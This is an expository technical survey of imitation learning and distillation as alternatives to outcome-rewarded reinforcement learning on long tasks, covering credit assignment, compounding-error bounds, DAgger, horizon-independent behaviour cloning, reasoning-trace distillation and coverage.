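# Learning long tasks by copying: demonstrations and distilled reasoning traces in place of credit learned from outcomes

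## Delayed reward, and what it means to copy instead

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by reproducing an expert's actions. Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training programs to make sequences of decisions, relies on a reward, whereas an imitation learner sees the expert's actions without a score for them. Engineers applied imitation to self-driving vehicles in the late 1980s and to helicopter flight in the early 2000s, and developers of language models use the same technique when they train a model on worked solutions. It is most appealing for long tasks where the reward comes only at the end, because a program learning such a task by trial and error must first succeed by chance and then work out which of its many actions led to the success. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described this second difficulty in 1961, and researchers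 still call it the credit assignment problem.

### The key and the door

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, isolated the difficulty of delayed reward in a small game called Key-to-Door. In the simplified version described in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent spends 15 steps in a five-by-five room that contains a key, then 90 steps collecting apples in a larger room, then 15 steps in a small room with a door. Opening the door earns 10 points, but only an agent that picked up the key can open it, and nothing at the moment of pickup shows that the key matters.

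A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, which in Key-to-Door runs from the first room to the last. The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of a task and its end, which is 120 in this game. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the horizon as a property of the task, independent of the system attempting it. Depending on the task, researchers count it in actions, conversation turns or tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An outcome reward is a single score for the final result, with none for the steps. Key-to-Door also gives points for apples, but without those points it has a pure outcome reward: 10 if the door opens, 0 otherwise.

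### Three jobs for the learner

The learner has to find a sequence of actions that succeeds. Trying actions to discover which ones earn reward is called exploration, and it can be hopeless without guidance. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a test of exploration called Deep Sea. The agent descends a grid for N steps, moving left or right at each, and earns the main reward only if it moves right every time. Random moves succeed with probability 2⁻ᴺ, about once in a thousand episodes when N is 10 and once in a million billion when N is 50. Each move right also carries a small penalty, so an agent that follows its immediate rewards learns to move left. Osband and colleagues ran three standard agents, and only the one designed with exploration in mind scored well.

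Strictly speaking, credit assignment begins after the learner has succeeded, when it must work out which steps earned the reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use Key-to-Door to separate this problem from exploration. Once an agent's experience includes enough successful episodes, they count a failure to learn as a failure of credit assignment, though they say how many are enough is an open question. The ordinary agents of Hung and colleagues failed in this way. They picked up the key by accident in a small share of episodes, which gave them successes to learn from, but they never learned to pick it up reliably. The varying number of apples obscured the key's effect on the total score. When the experimenters made the apple reward steadier, even a plain recurrent network learned the task, and it got worse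 again as they raised the variance.

A learner that knows what to do at each step must still do it correctly 120 times in a row. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, makes mistakes independently and cannot recover from them, it completes the whole episode only 30% of the time. At 0.999, it succeeds 89% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the ability to carry out many steps correctly, separately from planning and knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked the models to keep a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Without written reasoning, however, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The error rate per step also rose as the task went on, partly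 because models make more mistakes when they see their own earlier ones in the conversation. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason in writing before they answer.

Copying could help with any of these jobs, and a higher score afterward is not enough to tell which. Telling them apart requires knowing what the learner lacked beforehand. If it never succeeded on its own, the demonstrations may only have supplied a success. If it occasionally succeeded but could not build on that, they probably supplied credit. Whether copying helps the learner stay on course can be judged by how well its performance holds up as the task gets longer. Copying can also do harm here, because a learner that strays from the expert's path has no examples to guide it back, and its errors may compound.

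### Adjusting a policy from outcomes

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the agent runs an episode, receives its reward R, and shifts the parameters θ of its network according to the rule

Δθ ∝ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the parameters that raises this probability. With an outcome reward, R is the same for every step. A single episode therefore carries no information about which step mattered, and credit emerges only from averages over many.

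Suppose 5% of episodes in Key-to-Door end with the door open, so the average reward is 0.5. Most algorithms subtract this average before updating, so a success counts as +9.5 and a failure as −0.5. A pointless left turn in the apple room is equally common in successes and failures. It receives an upward push of 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.475 and a downward push of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so its probability doesn't change. Picking up the key occurs in every success and in few failures, so its probability rises. These results hold on average, but with only a handful of successes, chance coincidences can easily outweigh them. If no episode succeeds, every reward equals the average and no probabilities change.

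Many algorithms reduce the noise by discounting future rewards, which makes the problem of long delays worse. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. As Hung and colleagues point out, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its value. At 0.96, which they also tried, less than 2% remains, so the reward at the door has almost no effect on what an agent learns to do in the first room.

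Before language models, game-playing agents mostly started from random behaviour, and on long tasks with rare rewards they faced all of these problems at once. Sasikumar (2017) recounts in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* that DQN, the network that had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen, scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames. It explored by pressing random buttons from time to time, which almost never produces a long correct sequence. Even a lucky success might have taught it little, because Pignatelli and colleagues cite several studies in which standard algorithms struggled to learn from a few isolated successes.

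A language model starts from a better place. It is first trained to predict human text, which is itself a form of imitation, and afterwards it can often solve a new problem in at least some of its attempts. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, observes that reinforcement learning needs these occasional successes to get started.

### Adjusting a policy from examples

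Behaviour cloning is the plainest kind of imitation: ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of recorded expert behaviour. For each recorded situation the learner predicts the expert's action, and training minimises the log loss,

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

which is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the learner's policy gives to the expert's actions. An expert action to which the learner gives probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. If the agent in Key-to-Door had four possible moves and chose among them at random, a full demonstration of 120 steps would start with a loss of about 166, and training would drive that number down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that imitation removes the need for exploration, and that their analysis does not assume that the expert is optimal.

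*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two update rules, which are nearly the same. Both add up the gradients of log-probabilities, but reinforcement learning takes the sequences from the learner and weights them by reward, while cloning takes them from the expert and applies no weight. Cloning is thus equivalent to reinforcement learning on someone else's episodes with the credit for every step fixed at 1, as *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) puts it. On this view, copying does no credit assignment, so the expert's idle wandering in the apple room counts as much as picking up the key. In practice, the learner changes most at steps where it gave the expert's action a low probability, but those steps are not necessarily important.

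The behaviour to copy comes from four sources:

- **Humans.** Recorded play teaches good habits quickly. Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing*, warn that the result is often brittle, because recordings are expensive, may leave out situations that matter, and confine the learner to the strategies they contain.
- **Other agents.** A program that already plays the game can generate the examples, which helps when that program is too slow to play in real time.
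- **Stronger reasoning models.** A large language model writes out solutions and a smaller one trains on the correct ones. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, explains its popularity by the labour and cost of collecting expert examples by hand.
- **The learner's own successes.** The learner makes many attempts, keeps those that worked and trains on them, often over several rounds, a procedure that goes by the name of expert iteration.

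When a learner copies its own successes, it has done the exploring itself, so any gain cannot come from somebody else's search. Discarding the failed attempts is a form of outcome reward that gives successes weight 1 and failures weight 0.

### A reasoning trace as a long task

A language model that thinks in writing before it answers produces a reasoning trace, which can be described in the same terms as Key-to-Door. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) treats each token as an action and the problem plus everything written so far as the situation. The reward arrives only when the answer turns out right or wrong. Traces run from about 500 tokens on easy sums to 30,000 or more on hard competition problems. Models that act as agents, browsing or repairing software over 10 to 100 turns, often produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in one episode. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning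 method for language models, gives every token of an attempt the same credit. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter traces. In a long agent run, if one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes a failure, GRPO penalizes dozens of correct later actions just as much.

Cloning applies just as directly to language models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model further on example texts, minimises the log loss token by token. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives this loss in the same form as above, with the expert's solution in place of the expert's moves. Developers often run a short round of supervised fine-tuning, called a cold start, before reinforcement learning.

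Researchers can measure whether a language model needs help with exploration by using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has a pass@100 of about 87%. It can already find the solution, so training needs to make that solution more likely. If pass@k stays at zero even for large k, there are no correct attempts for outcome reward to reinforce, and a demonstration supplies a solution the model has not found.

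### Two directions of divergence

A teacher model can provide a probability for every possible next token as well as finished texts. The distance between its probabilities and the student's is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a weighted average of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome. The result depends on whether the average is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, as in forward KL, or the student's, as in reverse KL.

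Suppose that two equally good routes lead to the key. The teacher takes the left and the right route half the time each, and the student goes left 99% of the time. Then, with natural logarithms,

forward KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

reverse KL = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Forward KL is large because the student rarely does something the teacher often does, and it grows without limit as the student's probability of going right approaches zero. Reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 in this case, because the student does only things the teacher also does. If the roles are swapped, so that the teacher nearly always goes left and the student is split evenly, the two values swap too. Reverse KL is then the larger one, because the student often does what the teacher almost never does.

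*Distill Where You Fail* shows that cloning a teacher's outputs minimises forward KL. This pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do. Cloning is off-policy, meaning the student learns from sequences it didn't generate. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the sequences and the teacher's probabilities score each token. Thinking Machines use reverse KL for this, which lets the student settle on one of the teacher's approaches and corrects it in the situations it reaches.

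### Substitute or inheritance

Copying can be understood in two ways, both consistent with its formulas. The first is that copying replaces credit assignment, because the learner ends up with a policy that opens the door without anyone needing to know that the key mattered. The second is that copying uses credit someone else has already assigned. The expert learned by trial and error to go for the key, the demonstration records the result, and the student inherits it. Thinking Machines leans towards the second view. It holds that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on search, meaning making attempts and assigning credit, and that distillation is a shortcut to the final strategy that skips the intermediate ones.

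Copying and learning from outcomes differ in how they handle a flawed demonstration. If the expert makes a pointless detour on the way to a key, a learner trained to copy the expert learns the detour too. Removing the detour requires either a better expert or a learner that can compare outcomes for itself.

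## Theory: how mistakes grow when a long behaviour is copied

A behaviour cloner trains only on situations that the expert reached, so one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar ones where it is more likely to make another. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this compounding error can cost. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose that each correct step earns one point, that the learner errs with probability ε at each step, and that after its first error it is lost and earns nothing more. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs the remaining H − t + 1 points, where H is the horizon. The expected loss is therefore

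Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

With an error rate of 1%, a learner that can't recover from an error loses about 0.5 points out of 10, 37 out of 100 and 901 out of 1,000. If it could recover at once, it would lose only one point per error, or 0.1, 1 and 10 points respectively.

The square appears because a longer episode gives the learner more chances to err and more points to lose after an error. An outcome reward fixes the amount at stake, so the expected loss is at most εH times that reward. The loss can still be severe, since a learner with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 37% of 100-step episodes and about 0.004% of 1,000-step episodes.

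Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, found the same pattern in tasks with no fixed end, where the discount factor γ takes the place of the horizon. Their bound on the loss is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100.

The argument assumes a given error rate and does not show what rate cloning will reach. Ross and Bagnell illustrated the quadratic loss with a small example task, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning learns this task perfectly from one demonstration.

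### Asking the expert again

In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner runs its current policy, and the expert names the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. The learner adds these answers to its training data, retrains and repeats, so it sees examples of what to do after its own mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups on-policy distillation with DAgger as online imitation, in which the expert responds to the learner's own attempts.

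How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure this by the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and letting the expert play the rest, and the maximum is over all situations and actions. Let n be the number of demonstrations or, for DAgger, the number of episodes with expert answers. Let R be the largest possible total reward and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. Up to constants, the classical analysis bounds the loss of cloning by RH log|Π|/n and that of DAgger by μH log|Π|/n. When every step can earn a point, R equals H, so cloning's bound is quadratic in the horizon. DAgger's bound is linear if no single mistake loses more than a few points, but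 it is also quadratic if one mistake can lose all the reward.

DAgger's bound is no better for Key-to-Door without the apples. An agent that misses the key on its last step in the first room loses all 10 points, even if the expert takes over from there, so μ equals R.

Language agents' mistakes may often be easier to recover from. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) describes a test in which a stronger model took over from a student late in its episodes, at the points where the two disagreed most. The stronger model could still finish tasks from there, and in every environment it did better than the student did from the same points. Many of the student's mistakes were therefore recoverable, at least by the stronger model.

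### Why length need not matter

Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can be independent of the horizon, although for years the quadratic bound had seemed to show that cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Their result holds when the learner minimises the log loss and uses one set of parameters for all steps, the expert is among the policies the learner can represent, and the total reward has a fixed maximum.

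The proof looks at whole episodes instead of single steps. Minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, because the environment's own randomness is the same for every policy and drops out of the comparison. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. A standard result guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over episodes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. The horizon does not appear, since an episode counts as one observation however many steps it contains.

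To turn this distance into lost reward, let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert would choose different actions at least once in an episode. If they agree throughout, they earn the same reward, and otherwise the learner loses at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most R × ρ. For a deterministic expert, which always makes the same choice in the same situation, ρ is at most 4D², which leads to

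loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In the classical analysis, going from the situations the expert meets to those the learner meets adds a factor of H. Here it does not, because ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. Until they first disagree, the two take the same actions and so face the same situations.

If the learner chooses among a million policies and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 140R/n, so 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss below 10% of the maximum reward, whether each has 100 steps or 100,000. This is consistent with the example of a 1% error rate. If at most 10% of episodes contain a mistake and mistakes are spread evenly, the error rate is at most about 0.1% per step over 100 steps and 0.01% over 1,000, so a learner with a constant 1% error rate has not copied the expert this well.

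The bound requires no credit assignment, because it treats a disagreement at any step as if it cost the entire reward.

### Shared and separate rules

Foster and colleagues distinguish four cases for deterministic experts. When the steps share parameters, the loss does not depend on the horizon H if the total reward has a fixed maximum, and grows linearly with H if every step can earn a point. A learner with a separate rule for every step has H rules to learn, which multiplies the loss by H in both cases, making it linear with a fixed maximum reward and quadratic when every step can earn a point.

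The quadratic case matches an earlier result by Rajaraman and colleagues for learners that keep a table of actions for each situation and step, and learn each entry separately. With |S| situations and N demonstrations, any such learner has a loss of order |S|H²/N on some tasks, even if it can question the expert as it goes. This is because the learner has no information about what the expert would do, or where each action leads, in a situation it has never seen. When the expert is deterministic, giving the learner a full description of how the environment responds to actions reduces the growth to H^1.5 or less.

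Modern networks share parameters across steps, so the more favourable cases apply to them. In these cases, Foster and colleagues prove that no online imitation method can improve on cloning for every class of policies, as long as the learner can represent the expert. Online imitation can still help in particular tasks. For example, they construct a task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any bad consequences are easy to correct with the second.

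### Tests at different lengths

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same network design as its expert, so that it could represent the expert exactly. They then varied the horizon and rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not yield more total reward. Horizons ranged from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged walking figure, and in the Atari game *Beamrider*. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the walker's shortfall against its expert was largely independent of the horizon. In *Beamrider* the shortfall shrank slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because each demonstration then contained more examples. In a simple driving game it rose slightly.

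In the text experiment, a small transformer learned to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer of the same design imitated it. Here, by contrast, the imitator's shortfall grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since a longer string requires a more complex expert. They roughly measured complexity by the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, which grew much more with length in the bracket task than in the driving game. This explanation fits the theory, but the measure is indirect, and the experiment does not rule out compounding error as another cause. Reasoning traces are probably more like the bracket task than the walker task, because a problem that needs a longer solution is usually harder too.

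### Continuous actions

A learner can exactly match an expert's choice among words or buttons, but when the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint, it will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance fade on their own.

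The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would remain stable in both, but it would not be imitating either expert. A learner that follows the demonstrations with a smooth, deterministic policy destabilises one of the two systems, where a small deviation then multiplies at every step. At 10% growth per step, a deviation is 2.6 times its original size after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100. In a simulation of such a system, random control inputs eventually did better than all the learned policies, because the errors from random inputs did not accumulate.

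Action chunking is a partial remedy. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out without checking the result in between, which stops it from reacting to its own small errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without any control. For systems that need constant correction, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can always avoid exponential error. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise while the expert acts, so that the demonstrations show how the expert recovers.

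Much of chunking's success on real robots may come from making up for the policy's lack of memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies on four simulated and two physical tasks. Long chunks helped mainly when the demonstrator relied on memory that the policy lacked because it saw only the last two frames. Compounding error mattered too, but less, and policies that saw enough of the past did best without chunks.

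Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to them directly. Simchowitz and colleagues note that compounding error in discrete tasks is at most polynomial in the horizon.

### A small student and a large teacher

A small language model that copies a large model's reasoning traces meets most of the conditions for horizon-independent cloning. Supervised fine-tuning uses the log loss, a transformer applies the same parameters at every token, and a reward for a correct answer has a fixed maximum. The unmet condition is usually a deterministic teacher, because the large model samples its tokens at random. Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. With an outcome reward it still does not depend on the horizon, but halving the gap in reward between student and teacher can take four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice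 as many needed with a deterministic teacher.

The most doubtful condition is that the student can represent the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that it may fail when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They compare the student that training produces with the best one its network could represent. Even if the best possible student is at a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.0001 from the teacher, ordinary next-token training on traces of 10,000 tokens can produce a student at a distance of order 1, which has little in common with the teacher. More traces do not remove this error, because they reduce only the part of the error that comes from having too little data.

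Rohatgi and colleagues found a modified loss that limits the growth to roughly a factor of the length. They also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token, as online imitation does, can do better in the worst case. A method that compares whole sequences can avoid the growth in principle, but it is computationally impractical. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes another approach, in which a student that cannot represent the expert's policy may still learn efficiently online if it can represent the value of each action under the expert.

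Experiments with simulated robots support the emphasis on representation. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that could see the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The imitators saw only the last few observations, which did not always reveal the full state, so they could not copy the expert exactly. As the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, the gap between imitator and expert grew strongly under cloning and less under DAgger. Song and colleagues contrast this with similar tasks on which Foster and colleagues found no such growth, and suggest that a mismatch between learner and expert matters more than a shortage of demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect because they trained with squared error instead of log loss. Their imitators also lacked information, whereas a small language model gets the same text as its teacher but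 has less capacity.

Errors in the teacher's traces can also make longer tasks harder to learn. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert that takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and a learner that wants to match the expert without the errors. Learning from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. With η at 1%, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert about the learner's own attempts, the number grows only polynomially.

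They tested this on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out each intermediate result. The model learned fastest by cloning when the expert made no errors. When the expert had a 20% chance of error at each token, the model learned nothing from cloning or standard on-policy distillation, but a variant based on their theory reached perfect accuracy. This noise was severe, because the expert wrote only random tokens after its first error. Developers who keep only traces with correct answers would discard most traces damaged this way, though a trace with a correct answer can still contain a flawed step.

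### From bounds to trained networks

None of these results predicts how well a particular student will do. The upper bounds depend on how many policies the learner can choose from. A network with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. The formula for deterministic experts would then require nearly 900 billion demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 10%. Finer measures of complexity can improve on this count, but the simple bound also doesn't account for the skill a pretrained student already has, which is much of what it needs. The negative results prove that bad cases exist, but they don't show that reasoning traces are among them.

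The theory also explains little about how training behaves. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds if training only approximately minimises the log loss, but it does not predict how close a real run will come. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports instability in cloned policies even when the data are fixed, and links it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice and that online imitation sometimes helps, but they consider the field's usual assumptions too coarse to explain when.

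## Theory: what a demonstration saves a learner rewarded only at the end

Even an imperfect copy can be useful when a learner would otherwise have to find a success by chance. For example, a task might require 20 choices, each between two actions, and give a reward only if all 20 are right. As in Deep Sea, a learner that picks at random almost never succeeds, here about once in a million episodes (2⁻²⁰), and it has nothing to learn from until it does. A behaviour cloner needs only one demonstration, because that demonstration shows the right action in all 20 situations.

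Credit assignment is easy in this chain because every action in a successful episode was necessary, so a learner that reinforces all of them makes no mistake. Almost all of the work that a demonstration of the chain saves is therefore search. In Key-to-Door, by contrast, most of the moves in a successful episode are irrelevant.

### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a demonstration only to help their agent find the reward, not to train it on the demonstrator's actions. At first, the agent starts each episode from a state recorded near the end of the demonstration, where a few correct actions earn the reward, and learns from there by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each time it succeeds often enough, they move the starting point back a little, until the agent plays from the beginning.

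They analysed the method on the blind cliff walk, a version of the chain in which a wrong action sends the agent over a cliff and back to the start. The agent keeps a separate rule for each position, so what it learns at one position doesn't help it at another. On a chain of length N, a random agent that always starts from the beginning makes 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 moves on average before its first success, or about 2.1 million when N is 20.

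Now let the starting point move backwards, and suppose for simplicity that one success is enough to teach the right action at a position. When k moves remain, the agent already knows the last k − 1 of them. It has one choice to guess, which costs one wrong move on average, and then makes k right moves to reach the reward. The total over the whole chain is

Σₖ (k + 1) = N(N + 3)/2

or 230 moves when N is 20. Doubling the chain to 40 raises this to 860, while the random agent's total rises to about 2.2 trillion. A real policy-gradient learner needs more than one success per position, but when Salimans and Chen ran one they found the same pattern: quadratic growth with the moving start and exponential growth without it.

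Salimans and Chen found that their agent benefited from the demonstration only when the starting point moved gradually backwards from the end. Earlier researchers had also started episodes from demonstration states, but not in this order. The method requires an environment that can restart from any recorded situation, which a game emulator can do and a robot usually can't. Restarting is easy with reasoning traces, because the situation is just the text so far and a model can continue from any point in a worked solution.

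The demonstration thus removes the need to search for a long sequence of actions, but the agent still uses reward to assign credit within each short stretch. An agent trained this way on Key-to-Door would already know how to reach the door by the time it started in the first room. Picking up the key would then largely determine whether it earned the final 10 points. The apples would still add noise and the reward would still come late, but poor play in the later rooms would no longer obscure the value of the key.

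### Counting bits

Information theory offers another measure of what the demonstration saves. Learning that something with probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits of information, so a pass-or-fail reward provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per episode, where p is the learner's pass rate. This is at most one bit, which it reaches when the learner passes half the time. The essay *bits per sample*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares this with seeing the right answer, which provides −log₂ p bits and so teaches most when the learner is least likely to find it alone.

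In the chain, a demonstration provides 20 bits, one for each choice. A random learner's pass-or-fail result provides about 0.00002 bits per episode, so at that rate the learner would need about a million episodes to gather 20 bits. On this view, the moving start works well because it keeps the pass rate near one half, where each attempt provides almost a full bit.

The gap looks even wider for language models. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn at most 16 bits from one token of text, because there are about 100,000 possible tokens. Once the model predicts text well, this falls to about 3 bits. An episode of reasoning often exceeds 10,000 tokens, so the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, it provides less than 0.000001 bits per token.

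If outcome reward provides so little information, a model should need few adjustable parameters to absorb it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests this prediction using LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. Its reinforcement learning experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, however, small LoRAs fell behind once they ran out of capacity for the data.

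### Which tokens are worth copying

These figures are upper limits, and they include useless information as well as useful. Many tokens in a trace, including most word endings and many pieces of code and formulas, are almost certain given the text before them, so copying them teaches the student very little. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that models are uncertain at only a minority of tokens, which it calls forking tokens because they often determine where the reasoning goes next.

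A token that is hard to predict may still be useless to the student, since a teacher's turn of phrase can be as hard to predict as a key step in a proof. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) links the strong influence of poorly predicted tokens on training to verbal habits such as "Hmm" and "Wait". *InfoSFT* (2026) instead gives the most weight to tokens that the student predicts with moderate confidence.

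*Finding the Evidence* (2026) finds that a small minority of tokens accounts for most of the training signal in on-policy distillation. Students were confident at the intermediate steps of a calculation even when they wrote down a wrong value, so training them only on tokens where they were uncertain would miss these errors.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, compared the two kinds of signal by restricting how much a model could change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adjusting only a handful of numbers:

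| Training | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 84% |

The model scored 76% before training. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, so the reward distinguishes the features of a solution that matter. A demonstration carries no reward, so the student must store the wording along with the method.

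The comparison is limited because the supervised runs copied the dataset's own solutions, and Morris and colleagues note that training on a model's outputs might go differently. The Qwen models' earlier training data may also have included similar problems. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, which is surely too little to teach a model arithmetic, so reinforcement learning must mostly have made the model use abilities it already had.

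*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, that the reward's few bits are enough when the starting model needs only a small change to succeed, because they all concern success at the task. Oxford AIGI also concedes that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The bit count is therefore a poor guide to which method will learn faster when the model already succeeds fairly often, but a much better one when the pass rate is close to zero, because the reward then provides almost no information.

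### Coverage

Outcome learning needs a starting policy that already succeeds some of the time, a requirement that theorists call coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by

C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the starting model, π* is the best policy allowing for a penalty on moving away from that model, and the maximum is over all prompts x and responses y. Roughly, C is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up. In the chain, with a small penalty, it is about 2²⁰.

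They prove a lower limit for a simplified class of language models. Unless an algorithm checks the reward of a sizeable share of all possible responses, the number of samples it must draw is at least of order

min(C, exp(R/β))

where R is the largest reward and β the strength of the penalty. The proof hides a single good response among a vast number of others. The algorithm can keep sampling until that response appears, or it can search blindly through the model's parameters, which takes exponentially long when there are many of them. Clever exploration reduces the number of responses whose reward the algorithm has to check, but not the number it has to generate.

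The limit applies even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class as it learns. But the proof uses only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out a model becoming able to solve harder problems by mastering easier ones first. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi also show that exploring step by step can replace C with a smaller ratio for individual tokens, provided the best policy has a suitably simple form at every step.

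Copying can supply the missing coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They define a coverage profile,

Cov(N) = P[π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N]

which is the share of responses in the training data's distribution that the model produces at least N times too rarely. A low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. They prove that next-token prediction, which is the same training as cloning, lowers this share at a rate that need not depend on the length of the responses.

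The KL divergence between data and model, however, can grow in proportion to length. A few responses that the model almost never produces can dominate it, whereas the coverage profile counts each of them once. On a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@k better for large k. A student that fits the demonstrations more closely may therefore be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

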